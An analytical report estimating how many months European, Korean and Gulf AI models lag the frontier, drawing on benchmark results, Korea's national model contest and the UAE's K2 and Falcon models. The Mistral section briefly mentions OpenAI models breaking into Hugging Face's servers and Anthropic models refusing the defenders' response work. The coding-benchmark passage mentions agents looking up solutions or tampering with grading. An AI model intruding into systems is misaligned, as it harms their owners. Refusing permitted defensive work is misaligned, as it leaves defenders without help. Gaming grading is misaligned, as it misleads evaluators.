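Large 4 does best at coding. Mistral reports 48% on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, "effectively tied" with GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and says Large 4 used 47% fewer tokens per task. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's changes, Large 4 scored 19.7% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 19.3%. That 0.4-point gap is well within the standard error, which is more than three points with 132 tasks, although Mistral calls it the lead. On these results, Large 4 has caught up with the best Chinese open models at coding.

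The finished model is almost certainly no worse than the preview, even though the preview scored higher on the Coding Agent Index, at 49.8%. The preview's score is the average of three tests. On one of them, Terminal-Bench 4.0, the model then improved by 13 percentage points, which alone should have raised the average by more than four points. But in October Artificial Analysis replaced one of the other two tests, and the finished model was probably scored on the new set.

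The Terminal-Bench results are more puzzling. Mistral reports that Large 4 completes 41% of the tasks, but it completes only 25% in the Intelligence Index run. Both figures refer to the same 66 tasks, so the difference is ten or eleven tasks. Artificial Analysis averages three attempts at each task, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

The likely cause is the harness, the software that passes a model's commands to the computer and returns the results. For the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives every model the same plain harness, mini-swe-agent, which offers one command-line tool and allows 500 steps. It never shortens the record of earlier steps, so the transcript the model has to work with keeps growing during a long task.

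Each row in the Coding Agent Index is instead an "agent variant", meaning a model together with a particular coding agent and its settings, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. Mistral's 41% comes from a chart under that index's name. The score may be higher because a coding agent can summarise earlier work, offer better tools or prompt the model to check its results, or because Mistral trained Large 4 in a similar environment. Stricter policing of cheating cannot explain the higher score, since the index gives zero to any attempt in which the agent looked up the solution or tampered with the grading.

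A company that uses Large 4 inside a good coding agent will probably see results closer to 41%, but the 25% is better for comparing models because every model gets the same software. Mixing the two would be a serious error, since a chart that set Mistral's 41% beside a rival's score from the plain harness would hide months of lag. On Mistral's chart, at least, Large 4 still ties with the best Chinese model, GLM-5.3, which scores 40%. It trails closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, for which Nolan gives 60.9%.

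The three weeks of extra training seem to have helped little outside coding and security. The total Intelligence Index score rose by one point. Terminal-Bench makes up a tenth of the index, so a 13-point gain there would alone add 1.3 points, if it carried over to the plain harness.

Europe's lag is hardest to measure in cybersecurity. Large 4 scores 51% on Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index. Mistral's own chart places it third among open models, behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57% and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56%. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, nevertheless told Nolan that Large 4 was the best open-weight model "on cyber in particular and coding".

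On one part of that index, which requires a model to reproduce a real software flaw and then patch it, the preview scored 82%, the highest of any model. The finished version scored 79%, level with Xiaomi's. Mistral itself says that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero because they refuse to do the test, so the result is partly a measure of refusal policy, as Maier points out. A lag calculated from it would put Mistral ahead of the frontier. Mistral is ahead for a security team that needs this work done today, but not in what its models are able to do.

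Human evaluations of coding showed the same pattern as the benchmarks. In blind comparisons run by the firm Surge and published by Mistral, graders preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 in 64% of cases and to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 56%, but to Opus 5.5 in only 22%.

### Mistral's case for control

Mistral argues that its customers would rather have a model they control, adapted to their own work, than the one with the top score. Stock told Nolan that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare ask first for "business continuity", because they worry that a supplier could cut them off. Mistral also sells the environment in which it trained Large 4, under the name Forge, so that customers can continue the training on their own data.

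The part about control is largely right. Stanciuc reports that a compressed version of Large 4 runs on four Nvidia B200 or B300 chips, which many large companies can afford to own. But Maier notes that any company offering Large 4 as a service needs a separate commercial licence from Mistral. A bank can therefore run the model independently on its own machines, but a hospital that wants someone else to host it has to buy from Mistral or a firm Mistral has approved. Large 3 did not have this restriction.

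A bigger problem for Mistral is that Chinese open-weight models offer the same control and score higher overall, so control is a reason to choose Large 4 over Claude but not over GLM-5.3. When OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face's team first tried to respond with Anthropic's models. These refused much of the work, so the team switched to an open model from Z.ai. The episode supports Mistral's claim that defenders need models nobody can withhold, but the model that met this need was Chinese.

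Stock answers that China may restrict exports of its models. But customers would keep the weights they had, and Mistral could stop publishing new ones too. He also says that someone could alter a Chinese model so that it leaks a company's secrets. That risk is real, but customers cannot easily rule it out for a model like Large 3 either, since Mistral withheld its training data. Mistral's better argument is that a European customer can sue a French company in a European court, and would have much less hope against a laboratory in Beijing.

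There is little evidence that customers gain more from adapting a model than from using one with a higher benchmark score. Mistral quotes the American consultancy Booz Allen, which found that Large 4 matched other leading models at detecting vulnerabilities on Booz Allen's internal benchmark. But Mistral selected this testimonial to promote its own model, and it covers only one task. A proper test would compare an adapted Large 4 with an unadapted closed model and with GLM-5.3 adapted in the same way, because customers can retrain Chinese open-weight models too.

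Cost also weakens the case somewhat. Nolan reported that the preview of Large 4 cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability. Artificial Analysis puts the finished model at $2.06 per Intelligence Index task, down from $4.21 for the preview. If rivals' costs have not changed, Large 4 still costs about twice as much as they do.

Mistral's actions suggest that scores matter more than its sales argument implies. It spent the three weeks before publishing the weights improving coding and security performance, and it opened the announcement with rankings. Most plausibly, some customers first rule out every model they cannot control, and some of those rule out Chinese models too. They then want the best remaining model, and Large 4 has little competition there. The gap to Fable 5.2 matters to these buyers only if Large 4 is too weak for the job.

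### Other European models

Switzerland's Apertus, the best-known European alternative, aims instead to let outsiders check how it was made. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Along with the weights, they published the training code and documented the data. In the developers' own tests, the larger version roughly matched Meta's Llama 3.1 70B before post-training. That model was already behind the frontier when Meta released it in July 2024, so Apertus lagged the frontier by more than 13 months at release.

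The European Union has paid for several smaller projects. EuroLLM, from a group of European universities and companies, covers all 24 official EU languages, and its first main version had 9 billion parameters. The Latvian company Tilde trained the 30-billion-parameter TildeOpen on a European public supercomputer to serve languages that larger developers neglect. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium that started work in 2025 with a budget of about €37 million, is building another family of open models.

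The developers of these models mostly compare them with others of similar size, often on translation or individual languages, so their results cannot be used to calculate a lag in months. On a general index in English, all of them would probably trail the frontier by more than Mistral does. That may not matter much to a Latvian ministry that needs good Latvian, but one that wants an agent to carry out long tasks would have to use a model from Mistral or from outside Europe.

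## Measuring South Korea's lag

South Korea's best model, Motif 3, trailed the frontier by about six months when it came out on 12 August 2026. Six days later the government dropped its developer, the startup Motif Technologies, from the state contest to build a national model. The three models still in the contest, whose developers the state continues to back, trail the frontier by roughly nine to 15 months.

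### The contest and its rules

The Ministry of Science and ICT launched the contest in June 2025 and picked five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI. It planned to eliminate teams in stages until two were left. Nam (2026) reported in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* that the aim was at least 95% of the performance of leading frontier models. This target was more ambitious than it sounds because it allowed only a short lag. Claude Opus 5 led the Intelligence Index with 63 points in August 2026, so 95% would have been 60. At the frontier's pace that summer, a three-point gap was a lag of little more than a month.

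The state provides the teams with data and chips. Each team had about 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips in the first half of 2026, and the three remaining teams get about 1,000 each in the second half. An official put the cost of renting that many for six months at 40 billion won per team (about $30 million), according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*. Mistral used nearly four times as many chips to train Large 4.

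In return, the teams have to train their models from scratch. According to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, a team may use open-source tools but must develop its own architecture, data and training process, and must start from newly initialised weights. No outside licence may limit control over the model. The team must also disclose what it borrowed and comply with open-source licences.

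### Naver's disqualification

In January 2026 the ministry disqualified Naver Cloud under this rule. Naver's model handled video and sound as well as text, using encoders, components that turn images or audio into numbers a language model can process. Naver had taken the encoders' weights from another developer's open model and left them unchanged. The ministry also cut NC AI in that round, and later admitted Motif to fill a vacant place.

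Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed ones were a small part of the system, but the ministry had already finished its evaluation. The company accepted the decision and declined to reapply.

The case was more about Naver's skill in training models than its control over the encoders. Naver had its own copy of the encoders and a licence to use them, so no foreign supplier could have taken them away. Second Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung objected to teams "free-riding on someone else's training experience", according to the translated briefing in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project as Naver Cloud Fails to Advance* (2026).

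It was less clear how much retraining the rules required. Ryu said at the briefing that the problem was Naver's use of frozen weights, but also that a team starting from an open model should have reset its weights completely. Some further training would have saved Naver under the first standard but not the second. The ministry later promised more specific standards, including scores that depend on how much of the training a team did itself.

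Enforcement also relied heavily on the teams' own documents, which makes it toughest on teams that document their work honestly. Naver had disclosed the borrowed weights in its technical report, and ten outside experts reviewed the teams' reports and training logs. When both models are public, anyone can compare their weights and spot a component that a developer copied unchanged. Copying is harder to spot if the developer has trained the component further, and comparing weights cannot reveal training on a foreign model's answers.

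The government has since applied the contest's standard to "AI for All", a free public chatbot service. At least half of the service's models must be Korean ones that meet the standard, and no more than a fifth may be foreign (서, 2026, *'모두의 AI' SKT·KT·카카오 등 6곳 출사표⋯이달 말 사업자 선정(종합)*).

### The August 2026 scores

Four models reached the second round, and Artificial Analysis scored them on version 4.1.1 of its Intelligence Index.

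| Model | Developer | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Score | Gap to the frontier | Estimated lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | 314 | 13 | 47 | 16 | 6 |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | 250 | 15 | 37 | 26 | 9–11 |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 688 | 33 | 35 | 28 | 10–12 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | 750 | 37 | 31 | 32 | 11–15 |

Motif's lag comes from a direct match with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reached 47 points on 17 February 2026. The other three scored below any American model with a firm date on this version, so their matching dates are estimates, counted back from Sonnet 4.6. All three were public by 31 July, 5.4 months after Sonnet 4.6. Solar Open 2 scored ten points lower than Sonnet 4.6. The frontier rose by 2.65 points a month in the spring and summer of 2026, but by only 1.7 a month the previous winter, on version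 4.0. At those rates, ten points add between 3.8 and 5.9 months, for a total lag of nine to 11 months. The same calculation gives the ranges for the other two. Upstage and SK Telecom published their models somewhat before 31 July, so their lags at release were slightly shorter.

Claude Opus 4.5, another American model, released on 24 November 2025, provides a rough check. It scored 49 on version 4.0 and would fall below Solar Open 2 on the newer version only if it lost more than 12 points. Sonnet 4.6 lost only four. The three lags are therefore very unlikely to be much under eight months.

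The ministry said that Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and was the best model from outside the United States and China. It held that position for less than two months, until Mistral previewed Large 4.

### Why the top scorer went out

The index accounted for only 25 of the contest's 100 points. *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) gave the average and best score for each part.

| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | Average | Best score | Leader |
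|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 25 | 9.5 | 11.9 | Motif |
| Benchmark of the National Information Society Agency | 15 | 13.1 | 13.4 | SK Telecom |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 28.8 | 29.5 | LG |
| 49 heads of AI startups | 15 | 10.5 | 11.6 | SK Telecom |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.0 | 7.6 | LG |

Motif's 11.9 is almost exactly 47% of 25, so the ministry seems to have converted index scores proportionally. If so, each index point was worth a quarter of a contest point. Motif gained two and a half contest points on Upstage, for a lead equal to at least three months of frontier progress, and four on LG. In the user ratings alone, the best and worst teams were five points apart. Motif finished last, so it must have lost more points elsewhere than it gained on the index. Ryu said that it did worse than the others on usability and applicability.

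Defenders of the decision say a national project should choose this way. 이 (2026), in *[시론] 독파모 2차 평가를 보고...남은 과제는*, a column by an adjunct professor at Gachon University, argued that a benchmark score shows a model's potential, but only real use can show whether it is stable and affordable. The index does not test Korean law or administration. The three surviving teams also had services or industrial customers, or specific plans to reach them. Motif's restriction on commercial use is awkward in a model meant to serve the whole country, which supports the defenders' view whether or not the judges considered it.

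Critics can point out that the ministry asked for performance close to the frontier and then cut the team that came closest. Another column, 안 (2026), in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 독파모 2차 평가가 남긴 것*, blamed the failure to define what kind of project this was and argued that eliminating any of the four teams would have caused an uproar.

There was also a dispute about tuning models to benchmarks, or "benchmaxing". Around July, the American data company AfterQuery had offered contest teams data and methods that could raise specific benchmark scores, according to 서 (2026), in *[단독] 과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야*. Artificial Analysis told the ministry that it had found no sign of systematic memorisation or overfitting. Critics replied, correctly, that the firm sees only a model's answers, not its training data. That limits the check, but it is not evidence that Motif tuned its model to benchmarks,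 and Motif's score later held up about as well as DeepSeek's on harder tests. Two of the surviving companies wanted benchmarks to count for less in the next round, a change that would also benefit them.

It was reasonable to count usability, but the ministry measured it poorly. The people rating the models knew which company had made each one, and LG and SK Telecom are household names in Korea, while Motif is not. Ratings also depend on the website and tools around a model. An executive quoted in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) wanted the ministry to record exactly which version and system people had tried, so that others could repeat the test. The ministry says the public panel did not change the outcome, but it has not said the same about the 49 startup heads, who controlled more points.

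Motif lost its place in the contest but could still reach users. It joined the telecoms company KT's "AI for All" bid, one of three the government selected in late August.

### LG's fall from first place

In January LG led every part of the evaluation and scored 90.2 out of 100, but in August it had the lowest index score of the four. Part of this fall came from the change of tests. A quarter of January's benchmark points depended on targets the teams had set for themselves, and LG got full marks on those. On the common international tests it had the best result, but earned only 14.4 points out of 20.

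LG explains that it chose to build a much larger model, more than tripling the size of K-EXAONE. Its co-head of research, Lim Woo-hyung, said that small models could not close the gap with the largest foreign companies, and called the modest gain in performance a technical step that LG had to go through (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*). LG also saved time by "upcycling", or reusing the weights of its own earlier model in the larger one (정, 2026, *'독파모' 4강 승부처는 '효율'…모델별 전략 뜯어보니*). This apparently satisfied the from-scratch rule because the weights were LG's own.

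The explanation is plausible, because a model with 37 billion active parameters needs nearly three times as much computation for each training token as one with 13 billion. On the same chips, LG could therefore train on only about a third as much text as Motif in the same time, and reusing old weights would make up for only part of that. But Motif's result also shows that size did not hold Korean models back in 2026, and the larger size of LG's model has no measured benefit so far. If LG is right, its next model should gain much more than its competitors' from a similar number of chips.

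### The claim that the gap has narrowed

When Ryu announced the August results, he said the gap between the contest's models and the world's best had narrowed since the first round, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI* (Lee, 2026). The contest's own scores cannot support his claim. The average benchmark score fell from about 30 out of 40 in January to 22.5 in August because the tests had become harder.

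The Intelligence Index offers a rough test of whether LG's gap narrowed. No American model seems to have reached 47 before February 2026, and Opus 5 had 63 by August, so the frontier gained at least 16 points between the two rounds. LG's gap could have narrowed only if its January model scored below 15, which would mean that K-EXAONE 2.0 more than doubled that score. LG describes the gain as modest, so its gap almost certainly widened.

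The claim is more plausible if it refers to the best Korean model in each round. LG had the best benchmark results in January. If its January model scored no higher than its successor's 31 points, Korea's top score rose by at least 16 points. The frontier gained about as much, and the figures are too rough to show which rose more. But the improvement came from Motif, which had not taken part in the first round and was eliminated by the ministry on the day Ryu made the claim. The best model still in the contest was 26 points behind.

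By November the ministry was more cautious. Eom Yeol, who heads its AI policy office, put Korea's best score at 47, against 63 for the United States and 60 for China, and said the gap to the frontier persisted, according to 안 (2026), in *[K-AI 이노베이터] 엄열 과기정통부 실장 "AI 선도국 따라잡을 마지막 골든타임"*. If no Korean model had overtaken Motif 3 by then, the lag of Korea's best model had grown from six months to nine.

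### Ability in Korean

Researchers at Seoul National University tested Korean and foreign models on 9,396 items in Korean, and a foreign model came first in all seven categories (서, 2026, *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'*). This result counts against a common defence of Korean models, that an English index misses what they do best.

| Category | Best foreign model | Score | Best Korean model | Score | Gap |
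|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic science | Claude Opus 4.7 | 99.1 | Kakao's Kanana 2 | 95.4 | 3.7 |
| Instruction following | Google's Gemma 4 31B | 85.0 | Kakao's Kanana 2 | 76.6 | 8.4 |
| Advanced science | GPT-5.5 | 97.8 | Kakao's Kanana 2 | 88.5 | 9.3 |
| Understanding literature | Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | KT's Mi:dm 2.0 Base | 86.7 | 12.1 |
| Mathematics | GPT-5.5 | 96.3 | SK Telecom's A.X 4.0 Light | 82.2 | 14.1 |
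| Understanding emotions | Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.2 | LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B | 61.1 | 18.2 |
| Common sense and context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.4 | LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B | 69.8 | 23.6 |

The gaps are widest in common sense and emotions, where one might expect knowledge of Korean life to help the local models most. But the comparison is unfair to Korea's current laboratories because it used EXAONE 4.0, which LG presented in July 2025, and A.X 4.0, rather than the models from the August contest. GPT-5.5 came out nine months after EXAONE 4.0, which has only 32 billion parameters. The result for instruction following is harder to attribute to size, since Gemma 4 is no larger than LG's model.

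The study is good evidence that Korean developers had no lasting advantage in their own language, but it does not measure their present lag. The contest's domestic benchmark, which includes Korean, is also a poor measure of the lag because it hardly separates the four teams. They averaged 87% on it and the winner scored 89%, although their index scores range from 31 to 47.

### The third round and the frontier programme

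Reports emerged in September that the ministry might abandon the contest, but Ryu confirmed on 2 October that the third round would go ahead and select two finalists. The ministry had planned to choose them by the end of 2026 but now expects to do so in February 2027. Each finalist can use 1,000 chips throughout 2027 to develop models for particular industries, or apply to join a new, much larger programme.

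In the autumn, the ministry and the teams were still discussing whether to hide company and model names from the raters in the third-round evaluation, according to 김 (2026), in *[단독] 독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토*. Hiding them would remove one of the strongest objections to the August result.

The government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in the new frontier programme in return for equity. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reported that about 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion for training data, and that companies would have to match the state's money with private funds. The ministry first considered giving the work to the contest's two finalists. 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*, reported that Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament that raising a company's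 support from about 1,000 chips to more than 10,000 could look like favouritism, so the ministry switched to an open call. Motif could therefore compete again.

Despite the programme's name, its target is lower than the contest's original one. Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies and said that Korea could aim to come close to China's top models, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*. Based on China's average lag, that would put Korea about seven months behind the frontier, compared with little more than one month under the 95% target. That would still be an improvement for all three teams left in the contest.

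Some experts doubt that Korea needs both projects. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to prefer the frontier model if it succeeds, leaving little use for the contest's winners. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University pointed out that the contest also began as an attempt to build a frontier model, and asked the government to state the new programme's goals and timeline. Both spoke to Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. The ministry answers that many industries need cheaper, specialised models and do not need the largest ones.

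On 2 December 2026, parliament passed a 2027 budget with 9.4 trillion won for the science ministry's AI plans, including 4.6 trillion for chips, data and talent to build a top-tier Korean model (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*). The ministry had said it would open the call for applicants once the budget passed, choose the recipients around February and start the programme in March 2027.

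## Measuring the Gulf's lag

The Gulf's strongest model, K2 Horizon, trailed the frontier by six to seven months when it came out on 3 September 2026. South Korea's Motif 3 had trailed by about as much three weeks earlier. K2 Horizon comes from the Institute of Foundation Models, part of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a state-backed university in Abu Dhabi. The better-known Falcon models come from a separate government centre in the same city, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII). TII has switched from very large models to small, efficient ones, so its lag is a poor measure of the best the UAE can do.

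### From Falcon 180B to small hybrid models

TII released Falcon 180B in September 2023. It ranked first among pre-trained models on Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models, slightly ahead of Meta's Llama 2 70B. TII trained it on up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips. Mistral used fewer chips for Large 4 three years later, but each was much faster.

TII placed Falcon between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If that was right, GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model to reach Falcon's level, and the lag was six months. If Falcon was no better than GPT-3.5, the lag was about nine months.

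Falcon 180B also needed more than three times as much computation per token as Large 4, because it used all its parameters for every token. TII's later models were much smaller. Falcon 3, from December 2024, had at most ten billion parameters, and Built In describes it as a rival to Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral's models. Falcon-H1 followed in May 2025, in sizes up to 34 billion parameters.

Falcon-H1 is a hybrid of two ways of using earlier text. In attention, the standard method, the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. It can therefore pick out an exact name or number from many pages back, but the memory and work needed for each token grow with the length of the text. A state-space layer instead keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it after every token. In simplified form:

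*h*ₜ = *A* *h*ₜ₋₁ + *B* *x*ₜ

*y*ₜ = *C* *h*ₜ

Here *x*ₜ is the new input, *h*ₜ the summary and *y*ₜ the output. *A* sets how much of the old summary is kept, *B* what the new token adds and *C* what the layer reads out. The hundred-thousandth token takes no more computation than the first, but a summary of fixed size inevitably loses detail. Falcon-H1 runs attention and a state-space part side by side in each layer and combines their outputs. A little attention preserves exact recall, while the state-space part limits the computation needed for long texts.

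This design saves memory and time, but it doesn't make up for having fewer parameters or less training. Falcon-H1R-7B, a reasoning model that TII released in January 2026, scored 16 on version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index. That is respectable for seven billion parameters, since Mistral Large 3 scored only 23 with almost a hundred times as many, though it did not reason before answering. The Decoder reported that the frontier was at 50 when Artificial Analysis launched that version. The frontier gained 1.7 to two points a month that winter and spring, and at that rate the 34-point gap is a lag of 17 to 20 months. The true lag is probably longer, because the frontier rose more slowly before reasoning models appeared.

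### From K2 Think to K2 Horizon

MBZUAI released its first K2 model in 2024 and founded the Institute of Foundation Models in May 2025. (The name is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2 or SK Telecom's A.X K2.) The institute has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. Its models count as Emirati because the university controls the institute, but some of its researchers work in California and are subject to American law. The institute is also exposed to American controls on chip exports to the Gulf.

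In September 2025, the university MBZUAI (2025) and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, launched K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model that they said outperformed reasoning models 20 times larger. They also called it fully open, including its training data. But K2 Think was adapted from Alibaba's Qwen, whose training data Alibaba had not published, so the claim could apply only to the training that MBZUAI had added. Researchers at ETH Zurich criticised MBZUAI for exaggerating the model's abilities, according to the Financial Times' *UAE launches ‘sovereign’ open AI model to counter Chinese rivals*.

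The institute then trained its own base model, K2-V2, from scratch. The technical report *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the model outperformed Qwen2.5-72B and approached Qwen3-235B. Alibaba had released those models about 15 and seven months earlier, respectively, so K2-V2 was well behind the best Chinese open models even by its developers' account.

In January 2026 the institute, G42 and the American chip maker Cerebras announced K2 Think V2, a reasoning model with 70 billion parameters built on K2-V2. It used fewer than 2,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, the Financial Times reported, compared with the 3,000 that Mistral had used for Large 3. The university paid Artificial Analysis to evaluate the model before the launch, and the firm found it about as good as equivalent open models from Nvidia, OpenAI and Alibaba. None of those models was at the frontier, so the comparison does not show how far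 K2 Think V2 trailed it.

MBZUAI (2026) launched K2 Horizon, a family of six models. The smallest has 0.9 billion parameters, small enough for a watch. The flagship has 375 billion, uses 23 billion of them for each token, and has an Apache 2.0 licence.

### How far K2 Horizon trails

The flagship's independent score is 31, according to Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*. The component tests match version 4.3, so the score almost certainly belongs to that version or one of its minor revisions. The American models closest to this level date from early 2026 and have scores on version 4.1, so dating a match requires a conversion. Several models have scores on both versions:

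| Model | Version 4.1 or 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 or 4.3.2 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 42 | 26 | 16 |
| Motif 3 | 47 | 33.6 | 13.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 | 38 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August) | 53 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | 12 |

The first four are closest to K2 Horizon in strength, and they lost 13 to 17 points. Adding those points back to K2 Horizon's score gives it 44 to 48 on version 4.1.1.

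The developer's own results point to the top of that range. The Institute of Foundation Models' model card, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, includes a result for every test in version 4.1. Applying the weights that Artificial Analysis published for that version gives a total of 48. The same calculation reproduces the published totals for Claude Sonnet 5 (55) and GPT-5.6 Luna (52). But the institute appears to have run K2 Horizon's tests itself, so 48 is a best case.

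If K2 Horizon scores 47 or lower, its match is the same as Motif 3's, Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 17 February 2026. Its matching-date lag is then six and a half months. If it really scores 48, the likely match is GPT-5.4, from 5 March, and the lag is six months. Claude Opus 4.6 is another candidate and would make the lag seven months, since it was already top of the index by 8 February (Provenance Brief, *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, 2026). However, it has no known score on version 4.1.

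Using the trend of 2.65 points a month gives a similar lag, about six to seven months. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on version 4.1.1, 15 to 19 points above K2 Horizon's converted score. On version 4.3, K2 Horizon's measured score was 20 points below that of Opus 5. The gap to the frontier was 22 points if GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which both scored 53, had already been released.

K2 Horizon is much further behind on some tasks than on others. By the institute's figures, it scores 34% on a test of customer-service work in banking, better than GPT-5.6 Luna's 31% and close to Sonnet 5's 37%. On the physics problems of CritPt it scores 8.6%, half Sonnet 5's score, and it answers only 23% of factual questions correctly, against Sonnet 5's 40%. When it lacks the answer, though, it guesses less often than Sonnet 5. K2 Horizon may therefore be closer to the frontier for a company automating routine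 office work than for a physicist.

MBZUAI said it built the flagship to compete with leading open-weight models, but the best Chinese ones were already clearly ahead. According to Artificial Analysis, Z.ai's slightly smaller GLM-5.3-Flash scored 42 on version 4.3, 11 points more than K2 Horizon. *9 posts tagged “artificial-analysis”* (Willison, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 in mid-August. That is at least four points above K2 Horizon's converted score, though Qwen has only a fourteenth as many parameters. The two models need similar amounts of computation per token, because Qwen uses all of its parameters, but Qwen fits on far cheaper machines.

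Later in 2026, Chinese developers held the top twelve places for large open models in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*. The list uses the new Progress Index, which estimates general capability from all the firm's tests.

The institute's smaller models also face strong Chinese competition. MBZUAI called its 32-billion-parameter version one of the most capable models for running on local machines. But in the developers' own comparison, published on Hugging Face in *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF*, an early-stage version completed 37% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while the Chinese model Qwen 3.8 27B completed 80%. Further training may have narrowed that gap.

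### What full openness adds

K2's developers compete partly on openness. When a developer publishes its training data with the weights, outsiders can search the data for test questions to see whether a high score came partly from memorised answers. That check was missing from South Korea's dispute over Motif. Jasper Dekoninck, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told the Financial Times that MBZUAI's checks for such contamination in K2 Think V2 addressed some of his earlier concerns.

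Outsiders could also search the data for a foreign model's answers, which would help test a claim of independence. Eric Xing, the university's president, argued that companies take a security risk when they use open-weight models without knowing how the developers made them. Publishing the data reduces that risk, though nobody can read trillions of tokens closely enough to rule out every hidden problem.

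Code, training logs and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) are more useful to other developers than the weights alone. Logs record the settings and how training progressed, so another team can avoid repeating expensive mistakes. A lab that wants a better Kazakh model could start from an early checkpoint and add Kazakh text before the final stages of training. If the institute stopped publishing, others with enough chips could use its data and code to build a successor. With only the weights, they would first have to assemble the data and work out the method.

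None of this shortens the institute's lag, and it may help competitors catch up, since they get the same methods for free. Dekoninck also pointed out that being the best fully open model is a modest achievement when so few other models are fully open.

The flagship did not fully meet it at first either. MBZUAI said at launch that every K2 Horizon model came with its weights, code, training data and methodology. But on the flagship's model card, the institute says it has released the final checkpoint and that the data, training code and intermediate checkpoints "will be released". Until they are, outsiders can do little more with the flagship than with any other open-weight model under the same licence.

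### Rankings in Arabic and of sovereign models

Falcon does much better in rankings that cover only Arabic. TII released Falcon-H1 Arabic in January 2026 and said that it led the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard at every size. Mitchell (2026), in *UAE's Falcon-H1 Arabic tops Open Arabic LLM rankings*, gave these average scores and comparisons, all from TII:

| Parameters (billions) | Average score | Models that TII says it beats |
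|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61.87% | Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini and others with about four billion parameters |
| 7 | 71.47% | Qatar's Fanar-1-9B and Saudi Arabia's ALLaM 7B |
| 34 | 75.36% | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B |

The 34-billion-parameter version beat models twice its size, which is a real achievement. But those models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3, were more than a year old by then and had never been at the frontier. Measuring a lag in Arabic would require giving Falcon and the leading closed models the same Arabic tests. When researchers in Seoul made this comparison in Korean, foreign models won every category. Falcon might do better in Arabic, particularly in dialects, but its place on this leaderboard isn't evidence that it would.

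A ranking by the market research firm Counterpoint is an even weaker measure of capability. It covers more than 80 countries and 170 models and puts Falcon H1 first, according to Middle East AI News' *Falcon H1 tops new global sovereign AI index*. Counterpoint judged models on government-led ownership, whether the developer built the model from the ground up, depth in local languages and use by the public. Falcon led on all four, helped by its role in TAMM, an app for government services. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM and the UAE's Jais 2 and K2 Think V2 also ranked ahead of models from South Korea, Japan, India and France.

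The order is completely different on the Intelligence Index. On version 4.3.2, the preview of Mistral Large 4 scored 38 and Motif 3 scored 33.6, while the Gulf's best model scored 31 on what is probably a very similar version. Falcon, first in Counterpoint's ranking, is far behind all three. A government-owned model in wide public use can rank highly with Counterpoint even if it trails the frontier by two years. Counterpoint's ranking can therefore help an official judge whether a public service could survive the loss of a foreign supplier, but it doesn't measure how capable the replacement would be.

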